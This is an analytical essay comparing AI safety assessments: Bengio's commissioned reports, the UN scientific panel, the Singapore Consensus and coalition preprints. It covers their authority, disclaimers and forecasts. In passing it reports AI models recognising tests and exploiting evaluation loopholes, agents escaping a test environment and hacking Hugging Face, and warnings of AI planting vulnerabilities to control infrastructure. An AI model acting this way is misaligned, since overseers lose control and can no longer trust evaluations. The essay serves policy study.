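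In 2020 Brundage and colleagues noted that Western academics and technology company employees had written many of the existing ethics principles for AI, so the principles did not necessarily represent the interests or values of humanity as a whole. Almost all the institutions on their own title page were in North America and Europe. They also explained that they had concentrated on safety, security, fairness and privacy because of their backgrounds. Authors who ask to be believed mainly because of their expertise should keep to what they know in this way.

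Expertise is a weak reason to believe a claim when experts disagree. Yann LeCun, as eminent in the field as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, dismisses their fear that AI threatens human existence. Anyone who believes *Managing AI Risks* because leading researchers wrote it has a similar reason to believe LeCun. The interim report avoided this problem by describing both sides of such disputes, which made it safer to rely on but often left readers without an answer.

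The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* also claimed authority from representation. According to its executive summary, it brought together experts nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN "for the first time in history". None of the coalitions could match that claim. The report also claimed a fair procedure, stressing that its writers were independent and had full discretion over the content. The published rules and the panel's right to have its objections printed gave this second claim some support, although Bengio still judged criticism of his own draft.

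The claims had become bolder by 2026. In his first foreword, Bengio thanked the UK government "for starting this process". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the governments attending the Bletchley Park summit initiated the report, and his new foreword refers to a "mandate by world leaders". Those governments had welcomed a British project, and the Declaration they agreed to did not mention a report. Bengio also calls the 2026 edition "the most rigorous assessment" available of AI capabilities, risks and risk management. He may be right, but he does not compare it with other assessments, and as its chair he is poorly placed to judge its rigour.

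### Who stands behind the words

Notes on the title pages often explain, in different ways, that the people listed do not necessarily all agree with the text, although a long list of names suggests that they do.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, includes a note that authorship does not imply full endorsement by the people listed or their employers. The note applies even to the six people who led the work, so formally no named person vouches for every claim in the paper, though two of the six, Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek, gave addresses for correspondence. Including employers was a useful precaution, because some authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and readers might otherwise have taken the proposal for company policy.

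*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al.) has a similar note that authorship does not imply endorsement of the whole report, but it exempts the five lead authors, so at least those five endorsed all of it. The other 54 were listed for writing, research, review or taking part in discussions. The note does not mention employers, although staff of OpenAI, Google and Intel were among the authors.

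*Managing AI Risks* has no such note on its title page. Its authors called it a "consensus paper", and readers can reasonably assume all 24 accepted its main claims. Agreement was easier because the paper was only a few pages long.

The interim report has the most sweeping disclaimer. It states that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any particular writer or adviser, or of any government that supported the work. Taken literally, this is strange, because Bengio, the Chair, decided the final wording and presumably believed most of it. The 2026 edition instead states that it "does not necessarily represent" these views. This wording is more accurate because it warns readers not to infer anyone's opinion from the text without implying that nobody holds the opinions in it.

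| Report | Who vouches for every claim | Who answers for the text |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | The five lead authors | The same five, as corresponding authors |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | No named person | Two corresponding authors |
| *Managing AI Risks* | Apparently all 24 authors | The authors jointly |
| Interim report | No named person | Bengio, as Chair |
| 2026 edition | No named person | Bengio, as Chair |

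Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the commissioned reports, so critics know whom to blame for a mistake. But the disclaimers do not commit him to endorsing every sentence, much as a newspaper editor is responsible for articles without necessarily agreeing with everything in them.

A disclaimer is compatible with either near-unanimity on each point or a deep split over the central recommendation. If a paper makes 24 claims and each of its 24 authors rejects a different one, every claim has 23 supporters, yet no author accepts the whole paper. Readers could tell the two cases apart if the authors published how many of them supported each recommendation, but none of these reports includes that count.

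### "Supported by" and "backed by"

The people who publicised the commissioned reports were less cautious than those who drafted the disclaimers. The UK government's press release of May 2024 first describes "new research supported by over 30 nations", but later gives the number as 30. Apart from the word "over", the phrase is defensible, because the governments had supported the report's development. But readers will probably think that those governments accept the report's findings, an inference the disclaimer rules out.

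The press release also quotes 13 people praising the report, besides Bengio and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan. Seven were senior advisers to the report, five sat on its Expert Advisory Panel and one belonged to its writing group, so their praise is not independent. The most informative comment came from China's nominee, Yi Zeng, who was glad that the writers had incorporated his "major suggestions" at different stages. He did not say what he had suggested, but his remark is direct evidence that a government's nominee could influence the text by persuasion.

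Bengio's office chose its words more carefully in a February 2026 press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). It described the new edition as "backed by" the Expert Advisory Panel, not by the countries that nominated the panel's members. Even "backed" overstates the role of a panel that could only comment. The office also counted over 30 countries and organisations among those that had nominated members, which is correct only because the total includes the EU, the OECD and the UN as well as 29 countries.

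Publicity can also make a finding sound stronger. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could "reliably complete" some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The press release mentions tasks that would take "multiple hours", without the word "reliably". Both statements may be true, because an agent can sometimes finish a long task of a kind it usually fails. But someone who read only the press release would think the systems could be trusted with longer tasks.

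Some readers mistakenly attribute the report to a single government. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, an article for the university's school of public and international affairs, Ali called an edition of it "a recently released U.K. government report", even though Princeton had contributors of its own. The UK government had published the text and held the copyright, so it can look like a government report to readers who don't know who had the final say over the content.

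### What the United States withheld

The 2026 edition is a test of how much representation matters, because the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based, declined to back it. Bengio confirmed the refusal, saying that the US government had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one.

Governments did not have to approve the text, so it is not obvious what there was to sign. The United States probably withheld its name, which is missing from the edition's list of countries behind the panel. In his account, Bengio does not identify any finding that the United States rejected.

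The US government gave no public reason. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the earlier American panel member, did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision. American officials may have disliked the content, or they may have been withdrawing from international arrangements in general, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, shortly before the report came out.

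The second explanation looks more likely. Later in February, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said at the AI summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", a remark quoted in Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026). Bengio's group had also dropped bias and environmental damage, two subjects this administration was unlikely to welcome. President Trump had issued an order against "woke AI" the previous July. If content had been the main problem, the new edition should have been easier to accept than the previous one, at least on those subjects.

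Kratsios was not talking about Bengio's report, however, and the report governs nobody. His objection applies to it only if shared evidence is a first step towards shared rules. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave the Americans some reason to think it is. At the same summit, according to Common Dreams, he presented the UN's scientific panel as the start of a "practical architecture" for international cooperation on AI. Governments that do not want such cooperation may prefer not to help with early steps towards it, including literature reviews.

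The US government's refusal to be listed does not make any finding, such as an AI agent's strong performance in a hacking competition, less likely to be true. American researchers still wrote and advised, and the writers had received the US government's comments on earlier versions. The writers were summarising existing research, so they did not need US permission to use it.

Representation does have some indirect value as evidence. When nominees from rival governments read the same draft and neither complains of bias, readers have a reason to think the account is fair. The American comments may have served part of that purpose in 2026, but nobody outside the process knows what they were or whether the writers accepted them. The missing American name would be a warning about the text if the writers had refused important corrections, but would reflect American foreign policy if officials had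 raised only small points. Publishing the comments would show which of these happened.

The larger loss is practical. A finding that both Washington and Beijing had helped to review could have been a starting point for talks between them, and American officials can now more easily treat the report as other people's work. Bengio said that wider consensus was better for understanding AI. Anyone who cited the support of 30 nations as a reason to take the first publication seriously has to accept that losing the United States, the most important of them, matters. The scientists' case is no weaker, because it never depended on the number of nations supporting it.

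The refusal is also modest evidence that the report is independent. One powerful government declined to endorse the text, and Bengio published it anyway. If every government had needed to approve the wording, he would have had to change the text or give up publishing the report.

### Three statements from May 2024

Bengio's group had no track record to cite when it published the interim report. More than two years later, some of the report's statements are old enough to check. A statement was wrong if evidence available at the time contradicted it, and is outdated if it was true when written but the facts have since changed. Policymakers should stop relying on both kinds, but only the wrong statements count against the writers' judgement.

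The first of the three concerned cyberattacks. The writers accepted that general-purpose AI could partly automate some operations, such as social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access. But they said there was "not yet any substantial evidence" that it could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks.

That statement is now out of date. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report says that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. Late that year, attackers allegedly from a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a campaign that Bengio cited when he spoke to Transformer. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also cite security analyses by AI companies, which indicate that criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools to assist their operations.

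The competition result is the most relevant to the original wording because an agent that finishes ahead of about 95% of the teams has done demanding work itself, even if a competition is tidier than a real network. Helping a human attacker is not automation, and companies choose what to publish from their own investigations.

All this evidence dates from 2025 or later, so it does not show that the writers were wrong in May 2024. Showing that would require earlier results that they missed or undervalued. By writing "yet", they also signalled that they expected change, and the executive summary listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks that could emerge as capabilities advanced. But the statement, though accurate at first, became unreliable within about 18 months, and an official still using it to plan a country's cyber defences in 2026 would have been badly misinformed.

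The statement on biological weapons is harder to assess. The finding of no strong evidence applied only to "current" systems, and the writers warned that future large-scale threats were hard to rule out. They compared AI's help with how easily people could obtain dangerous pathogens using the internet alone. That is the right comparison, because "uplift" means the help that AI adds to what a person could find without it.

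Tests of newer models can show how long readers could safely rely on a statement about the models of early 2024, but they cannot refute it. During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. AI systems had also matched or exceeded experts on some relevant tests, including one on troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

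Neither development proves uplift. A test of knowledge does not show whether a novice gets further in a laboratory with a chatbot than with a search engine, and "could not rule out" expresses uncertainty about a danger without measuring it. The evidence summarised in the 2026 edition therefore makes the earlier statement a poor guide to later models, but does not show that the statement was wrong.

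The change in how people treated missing evidence is as important as the new test results. In May 2024, a lack of evidence that AI was dangerous seemed mildly reassuring. By 2025, several developers treated a lack of evidence that their models were safe as sufficient reason for precautions. They had moved the burden of proof, based on a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake would be. The interim report's warning about future systems proved more useful than its reassurance about current ones.

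### A projection that may never have a clear answer

The third statement was the projection that, if trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the largest amount of computing power used in 2023. Three years of fourfold annual growth give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which is within that range.

Checking the projection requires a figure for 2023. The largest training budget that a developer had made public was that of Inflection-2, at about 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. On that basis the projected range is:

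- 40 × 10²⁵ = 4 × 10²⁶ operations at the lower end;
- 100 × 10²⁵ = 10²⁷ operations at the upper end.

But Inflection-2 was only the largest publicly reported case. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power was used for GPT-4, which also came out in 2023. If an undisclosed model used twice as much as Inflection-2, both ends of the range would double.

The same difficulty affects the models of 2026. The interim report includes a chart of training budgets, with a caution that estimates for recent undisclosed models may be off by a factor of five. If an analyst estimated a new model's budget at 60 times the 2023 maximum, with the same margin of error, the true multiple could be anything from 12 to 300, a much wider range than the projected 40 to 100. Unless the developers of the largest models publish their figures, outsiders may not know whether the projection was right, even after the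 year-end deadline.

The opening "if" also protects the writers. If the true multiple turned out to be 20, they could reply that the trends had not continued, and the sentence would still be correct. They had good reason to include the condition, since they also described possible bottlenecks in data, chips, money and electricity. But readers learn little from such a conditional projection beyond the growth rate they already had.

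The writers also expected training methods to become 3 to 20 times more efficient over the same period. Multiplying the two ranges gives an effective increase of 120 to 2,000 times. Someone planning for the lower figure would prepare for very different models than someone planning for the upper one.

By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements were coming increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. Developers were still getting better results by training larger models, but the size of the initial training run explained less of the progress than before. Even if the interim report's projection was correct, its clearest number therefore measured only part of what policymakers needed to know.

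### A warning from October 2023

The same test applies to the coalitions. In *Managing AI Risks*, Bengio and colleagues noted that AI assistants were already co-writing a large share of the world's computer code. They warned that future autonomous systems with undesirable goals "could insert and then exploit security vulnerabilities" to control the computers behind banking, supply chains, armed forces and governments. Such systems might acquire these goals by accident or from a malicious person.

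One claim in the warning is that AI systems would become skilled enough to find and exploit weaknesses in software. This claim has gained support, since by early 2026 they could discover vulnerabilities that criminals could use. The other claims are that a system would plant a weakness, use it later and gain control of vital infrastructure. Reports of criminals using AI tools do not test these claims, because the criminals decide what to attack. Testing them would require cases in which an AI system attacked computers without instructions to do so, and investigators would have to establish whether it had created the weakness itself.

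Nothing known in 2023 ruled out the warning, and later events can't easily disprove it. It describes something that "could" happen with "future AI systems" and gives no date, so the fact that it hasn't happened so far doesn't refute it. The paper's remark about computing power has a similar weakness. It said that technology companies had enough cash to make training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger "soon", but it did not define "soon" or forecast whether companies would spend the money.

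Another of their warnings has proved more accurate. They expected more capable systems to show failures that researchers had seen "only in theoretical models", and suggested that AI might learn to pretend to obey. By 2026, models more commonly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He was reasonably appealing to his record, although a model that recognises a test is not necessarily pretending to obey.

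These examples do not show that the coalition had better foresight than the commissioned report's writers, because a group that warns of many dangers without dates will often seem to have foreseen whatever happens. Writers who describe the evidence at one moment will often seem complacent once it changes. The interim report's cyber statement was precise enough for later events to make it out of date, and that precision is a merit in a document meant to inform decisions.

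A fair comparison would need predictions with dates and probabilities, because a claim that something "could" happen can't be scored. Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability they gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, somebody who gave it an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while somebody who gave it 20% scores 0.64. One score proves little, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but an average over many predictions shows whose probabilities deserve trust.

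Bengio's group took a step in this direction with the 2026 edition, which drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. If later editions published grades for those forecasts, including the ones that failed, the series could begin to claim authority from its record instead of its contributors' names.

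## Succession: whether the commissioned report replaced the coalition paper

The interim report came out after the five coalition preprints, but that alone does not make it their successor. The word can mean three things, and each needs different evidence:

- *Replacement*: researchers stop writing coalition preprints because the commissioned report now does the job. A sharp fall in such papers after May 2024 would support this, as would their best-known authors giving up the form.
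- *Inheritance*: the commissioned report takes over people, topics and sources from the coalitions. Author lists and reference lists can show this.
- *Division of labour*: both forms continue, and each keeps a task that the other does badly. The best evidence would be writers of one form deliberately leaving work to the other, or relying on its results.

Inheritance is compatible with either of the other two, but complete replacement would leave no labour to divide.

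### What the interim report took from the coalitions

The commissioned report's inheritance from coalition papers is the easiest link to establish. Bengio and five of his co-authors on *Managing AI Risks* contributed to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which also contains much of the case for regulation made in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The report cites both *Managing AI Risks* and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint with many authors. One of them, Stephen Casper, belonged to Bengio's writing group.

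These two citations are weak evidence of influence, because the interim report cites more than 200 sources and writers also cite work they disagree with. They do show that Bengio's group treated coalition preprints as part of the literature it had to summarise. When the interim report and a preprint by its Chair express the same view, they may therefore not be independent sources for it.

Bengio's group posted the interim report on arXiv in November 2024, six months after the UK government published it. Researchers routinely search arXiv, so the posting probably reached people who do not follow British government publications. The report still differed from a coalition preprint because a government had asked for it and set the rules.

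### How the report became a series

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 was the second of two publications that the UK government had promised in its rulebook. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, joined the 30 countries, the EU and the UN in nominating panel members. In October and November 2025 Bengio's group published two shorter "key updates", the first on capabilities and the second on safeguards and risk management. The group explained that AI was changing too quickly for one report a year. The interim report's statement about cyberattacks became unreliable within about 18 months, which supports that reasoning. But faster publication leaves dozens of nominees and reviewers less time to comment.

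The second full edition followed in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues list Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as its lead writers. Daniel Privitera, who had led the writing in 2024, and Sören Mindermann, who had coordinated the scientific work, advised Bengio on planning and later acted as consultants. The project had continued through a change of leading staff, which none of the five coalitions had to manage because they had no duty to produce another edition.

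The series has not yet had to replace its Chair or its hosts. In February 2026 nine of the 14 Secretariat staff worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, and the British state still owned the text. The UK government had originally promised only two publications, so the second edition depended on its willingness to continue. An international organisation could host the series more permanently, but its member governments might want more control over the wording.

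### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second commissioned body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by resolution 79/325 in 2025. It appointed the 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the Assembly chose them for their expertise in AI and related fields. The panel is balanced by gender and has members from all five UN regional groups. Its elected co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

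The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and finished its *Preliminary Report* about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. It published the report on 1 July, five days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the report's web page, the next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel may also issue shorter briefs on single subjects.

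The panel's mandate is much stronger than the one Bengio received in 2023, because the UN General Assembly, a standing body of member states, set up the panel and asked for a report every year.

| | Interim report, 2024 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A UK initiative that other governments supported | A General Assembly resolution |
| Choice of experts | Governments chose the advisory panel; Bengio chose the writers and senior advisers | The General Assembly appointed all 40 members |
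| Control of the wording | Bengio, as Chair | The panel's members |
| Subject | General-purpose AI, mainly its risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses |
| Policy | No recommendations | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" |
| Staff | UK officials and one person from Mila | Coordinated by the UN's digital technology office |

The largest difference is that governments' nominees in 2024 advised on a text that other people wrote, while the UN panel's members are responsible for the text. Bengio therefore has less power as co-chair than he had as Chair, because no rule like the UK's lets him settle a dispute alone.

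The UN is also clearer about whom its experts speak for than the interim report was about the officials on its panel. The UN's experts serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. This promise can't remove every pressure on a scientist whose government controls research funding, but it gives members a reason to refuse instructions and critics a standard to judge them by.

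This arrangement also separates a country's scientists from its government's policy. The panel has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, although the US government had refused to back Bengio's 2026 edition. Country labels do not always show where members work. The UN lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, but she was at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States when she helped write the interim report.

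Only four of the UN panel's 40 experts had a listed role in the interim report: Heidari; Bengio; Balaraman Ravindran, whom India had nominated as an adviser; and Teresa Ludermir, a senior adviser from Brazil. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee in 2024, now coordinates the panel's Secretariat. These five people gave the UN some experience from the UK project.

### Review and recommendations at the UN

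In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a UN advisory council that could change a report's wording by a two-thirds vote. The UN panel says it had full discretion over the content of its preliminary report, so even a large majority of governments could not have overruled the scientists. The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and do not expect one another to endorse every point.

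They planned to consult outside experts more widely after publication, whereas Bengio's advisory panel had commented on a full draft before the interim report appeared. The UN text probably needed more checking. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous", and the reference list gives the same *Science* article twice in a row. These slips do not affect the findings, but they suggest that three months was a tight schedule.

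The panel also has more varied funders than the interim report had. It thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. Three United Nations University staff members helped with drafting and editing but answered to the panel on substance, a useful safeguard that the UK's rules lacked.

On policy, the UN panel went further than Bengio's group in 2024. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary company commitments, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. It lists this as an evidence gap and may publish a separate brief on it. Experts can describe policies and ask whether they work while leaving the choice to governments, so the UN report supports the view that the interim report could have done the same.

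In places, however, the members move from description to advice. They write that a balanced approach "would draw on a wide instrument spectrum", combining binding law with voluntary measures. They also call for more sustained dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists, and describe a UN platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. They mention many other venues and do not insist on this one. Even so, a government that dislikes international institutions will notice that a UN body has recommended more work for the UN.

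### How the two commissioned bodies share the work

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a UN process covering AI broadly and a separate, independent annual report on the risks of advanced AI. The UN process would engage all member states, while the report could stay narrower and more technical.

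Something close to this has happened, partly by design. Bengio and colleagues write that they narrowed the 2026 edition to complement other assessments, including the UN panel's. The UN report covers at least three of the subjects they dropped (bias, environmental effects and privacy), as well as human rights, education and elections. The UN panel also gives more attention to AI's benefits and cites, for example, AlphaFold's predictions of more than 200 million protein structures.

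The UN panel's report is also less detailed than the one from Bengio's group. Its main text, including front matter, ends on page 46, while Bengio's group takes about 130 pages to cover a narrower subject. A minister who wants an overview can start with the UN report, but an official who has to write rules for testing AI models will need the longer one.

The two reports still overlap considerably. Both cover cyberattacks, jobs and loss of human control, and both present an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act too late if they wait for firm evidence or choose badly if they act early. The United Nations panel says that over a billion people use conversational AI each week. Five months earlier, Bengio's group had put weekly users of the leading AI systems at 700 million or more. Use may have grown, or the two groups may have counted different products. Readers cannot tell from the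 numbers alone, and two official series will produce more figures that are hard to compare unless they agree on definitions.

Neither of the two commissioned bodies offers a general assessment of military AI, although governments disagree about it at least as much as about chatbots. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military uses, and the interim report had left autonomous weapons to other forums.

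### The Singapore Consensus as a mixed case

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) does not fit neatly into either kind of report. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss which AI safety research was most urgent. A committee of eight academics, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had prepared a draft. The draft went through several rounds of changes as participants commented in writing and in person.

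The document resembles a coalition preprint in its academic committee and its posting on arXiv, but differs in the government's involvement. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body. Two others, Mindermann and Casper, had helped write the commissioned report. Contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, as many coalition preprint authors had.

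The group took much of its material from the commissioned report. It drew research proposals from the January 2025 edition and about a dozen other agendas, and adopted that edition's definition of general-purpose AI. It wrongly described the edition as "backed by 33 governments"; the 33 nominating bodies were 30 countries and three international organisations.

Singapore organised a second meeting in May 2026, which led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The contributors, again more than 100 and now from 13 countries, call it an "agenda-focused complement" to the *International AI Safety Report*. They added a fourth research area, *societal resilience*, to the original three of assessing, building and controlling AI systems. It covers preparation for failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. A companion report sets out ten principles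 for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

The Singapore group could give developers a direct part in the work, which Bengio's rules had prevented in May 2024. The 2026 contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Their involvement matters for research priorities because many of the proposed methods will work only if developers use them.

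The contributors say their consensus is "not a policy document", and the 2025 version explicitly excluded research on AI policy. But in 2026 they wrote that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and ways of holding developers to account. They urged the leaders of AI powers and companies to agree on sharing information. This is general advice, much like the interim report's call for resources.

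The word "consensus" also calls for some caution, because people who accept an invitation to a conference on AI safety research are likely to agree that such research matters. Their agreement on which problems to study first is more informative, but it does not show what researchers who did not attend would have said.

### Coalition papers since May 2024

The commissioned report has not replaced the coalition preprint, and people who led earlier coalitions are still writing preprints. In January 2026, shortly before the second commissioned edition came out, 48 authors posted *Frontier AI Auditing*, a preprint on how outsiders should check the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. Miles Brundage, its first author, had led the coalitions of 2018 and 2020. Markus Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe, who had helped to steer *Frontier AI Regulation*, were also among the authors, as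 was Bengio.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is an even clearer example. It examines whether AI systems could speed up their own development, and defines an "intelligence explosion" as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. At least nine of its 22 authors had co-written one of the five earlier preprints, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Anton Korinek, who now lists Anthropic as an affiliation alongside the University of Virginia. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also took part.

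No government appears to have asked for the paper. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites it as the second paper of 2026 in a series run by the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy. Alan Chan, the first author, works at the Centre, and Christoph Winter and Mindermann work at Cambridge AI Safety and Policy. A regular series gives a self-organised group a little of the permanence that the commissioned report has, but nobody outside the two organisations can require another issue.

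The argument begins with a feedback loop in which AI systems take over more of the work of AI researchers, which produces better AI systems that can take over still more. The loop speeds up only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires. Economists summarise this balance as the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

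Suppose AI systems do all the research and *r* is 1.5. Doubling the total effort then makes the software about 2.8 (2^1.5) times as efficient, so the same computers can run about 2.8 times as many automated researchers. The workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty grows faster and progress slows.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that, if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

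Both conditions are hard to meet. The estimates rest on limited data, and the authors admit the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the process. Training runs can last three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. The calculation shows that an intelligence explosion is consistent with what researchers know, but not that one is likely.

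### What the September paper could do that a commissioned report could not

The paper contains a new calculation, whereas the UK's rulebook confined Bengio's writers to summarising existing research. The paper also recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, placing independent auditors inside some of those companies, limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular research work in data centres. Paragraph 11 of the rulebook would have ruled out all of this.

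Volunteer coalitions could also choose when to publish. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their intended environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, Chan and colleagues used the incident to illustrate how people might lose control of AI systems. Bengio's 2026 edition and the UN's preliminary report had both come out before the incident.

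Company authors brought knowledge and conflicting interests, as they usually do. Much of the evidence that AI now does AI research comes from the companies, including Anthropic's estimate that its systems completed 26% of its research work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. Two of the paper's authors have ties to Anthropic. Large developers might also gain from rules that slow their rivals, and the paper warns that a government could design such rules to favour one company. But the paper, which an OpenAI employee helped write, plainly describes the failures of OpenAI's agents and calls for more outside scrutiny of AI companies.

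The contrast with the commissioned report is sharpest on the automation of AI research. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote in that report that progress until 2030 might slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research. They did not say which was most likely. In September Bengio and his co-authors wrote that AI was "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years". Seven more months of results account for part of the difference. But a group that chooses its own members and subject can also commit itself to a judgement that a report for some 30 governments would probably present as one view among several.

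The September paper also cites the commissioned report, using the 2026 edition for the risks of advanced AI and the difficulty of using AI systems to oversee other AI systems. It then devotes its own pages to the mechanism and the policies. In 2023, *Managing AI Risks* had to set out the dangers itself before it could propose anything. The commissioned report has therefore taken over part of the coalition paper's role, the general survey of evidence, and left the coalitions freer to argue about what to do.

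A few prominent papers are enough to show that coalition preprints still appear, but not whether they have become more or less common since 2024. That would require a count with a fixed definition of a coalition, adjusted for the growth of AI research as a whole. Coalition preprints continue because they do a different job from the commissioned reports. As long as governments ask for scientific reports that make no policy recommendations, researchers who want to recommend policies will need to publish elsewhere.

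### The same people in several reports

Commissioned reports and coalition papers have different roles, but some of the same people work on both. Within eight months in 2026, Bengio chaired the second commissioned edition, co-chaired the UN panel, sat on the Singapore steering committee and co-wrote the paper on an intelligence explosion. Mindermann advised on the commissioned edition, was a lead writer of the Singapore document and co-wrote the intelligence explosion paper. Tom Davidson, Sam Manning and Girish Sastry wrote for both the commissioned edition and the September paper.

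Shared authors help each group use the others' work, but they also make agreement between the reports less informative. Suppose that each of four reports has a 20% chance of being wrong about some danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four rely on one person's judgement, the chance is still 20%. The real figure would lie in between, because each report had dozens of other contributors, many of whom worked on only that one. A policymaker who finds the same warning in all four should check whether the reports rest on different evidence before treating them as four separate confirmations.
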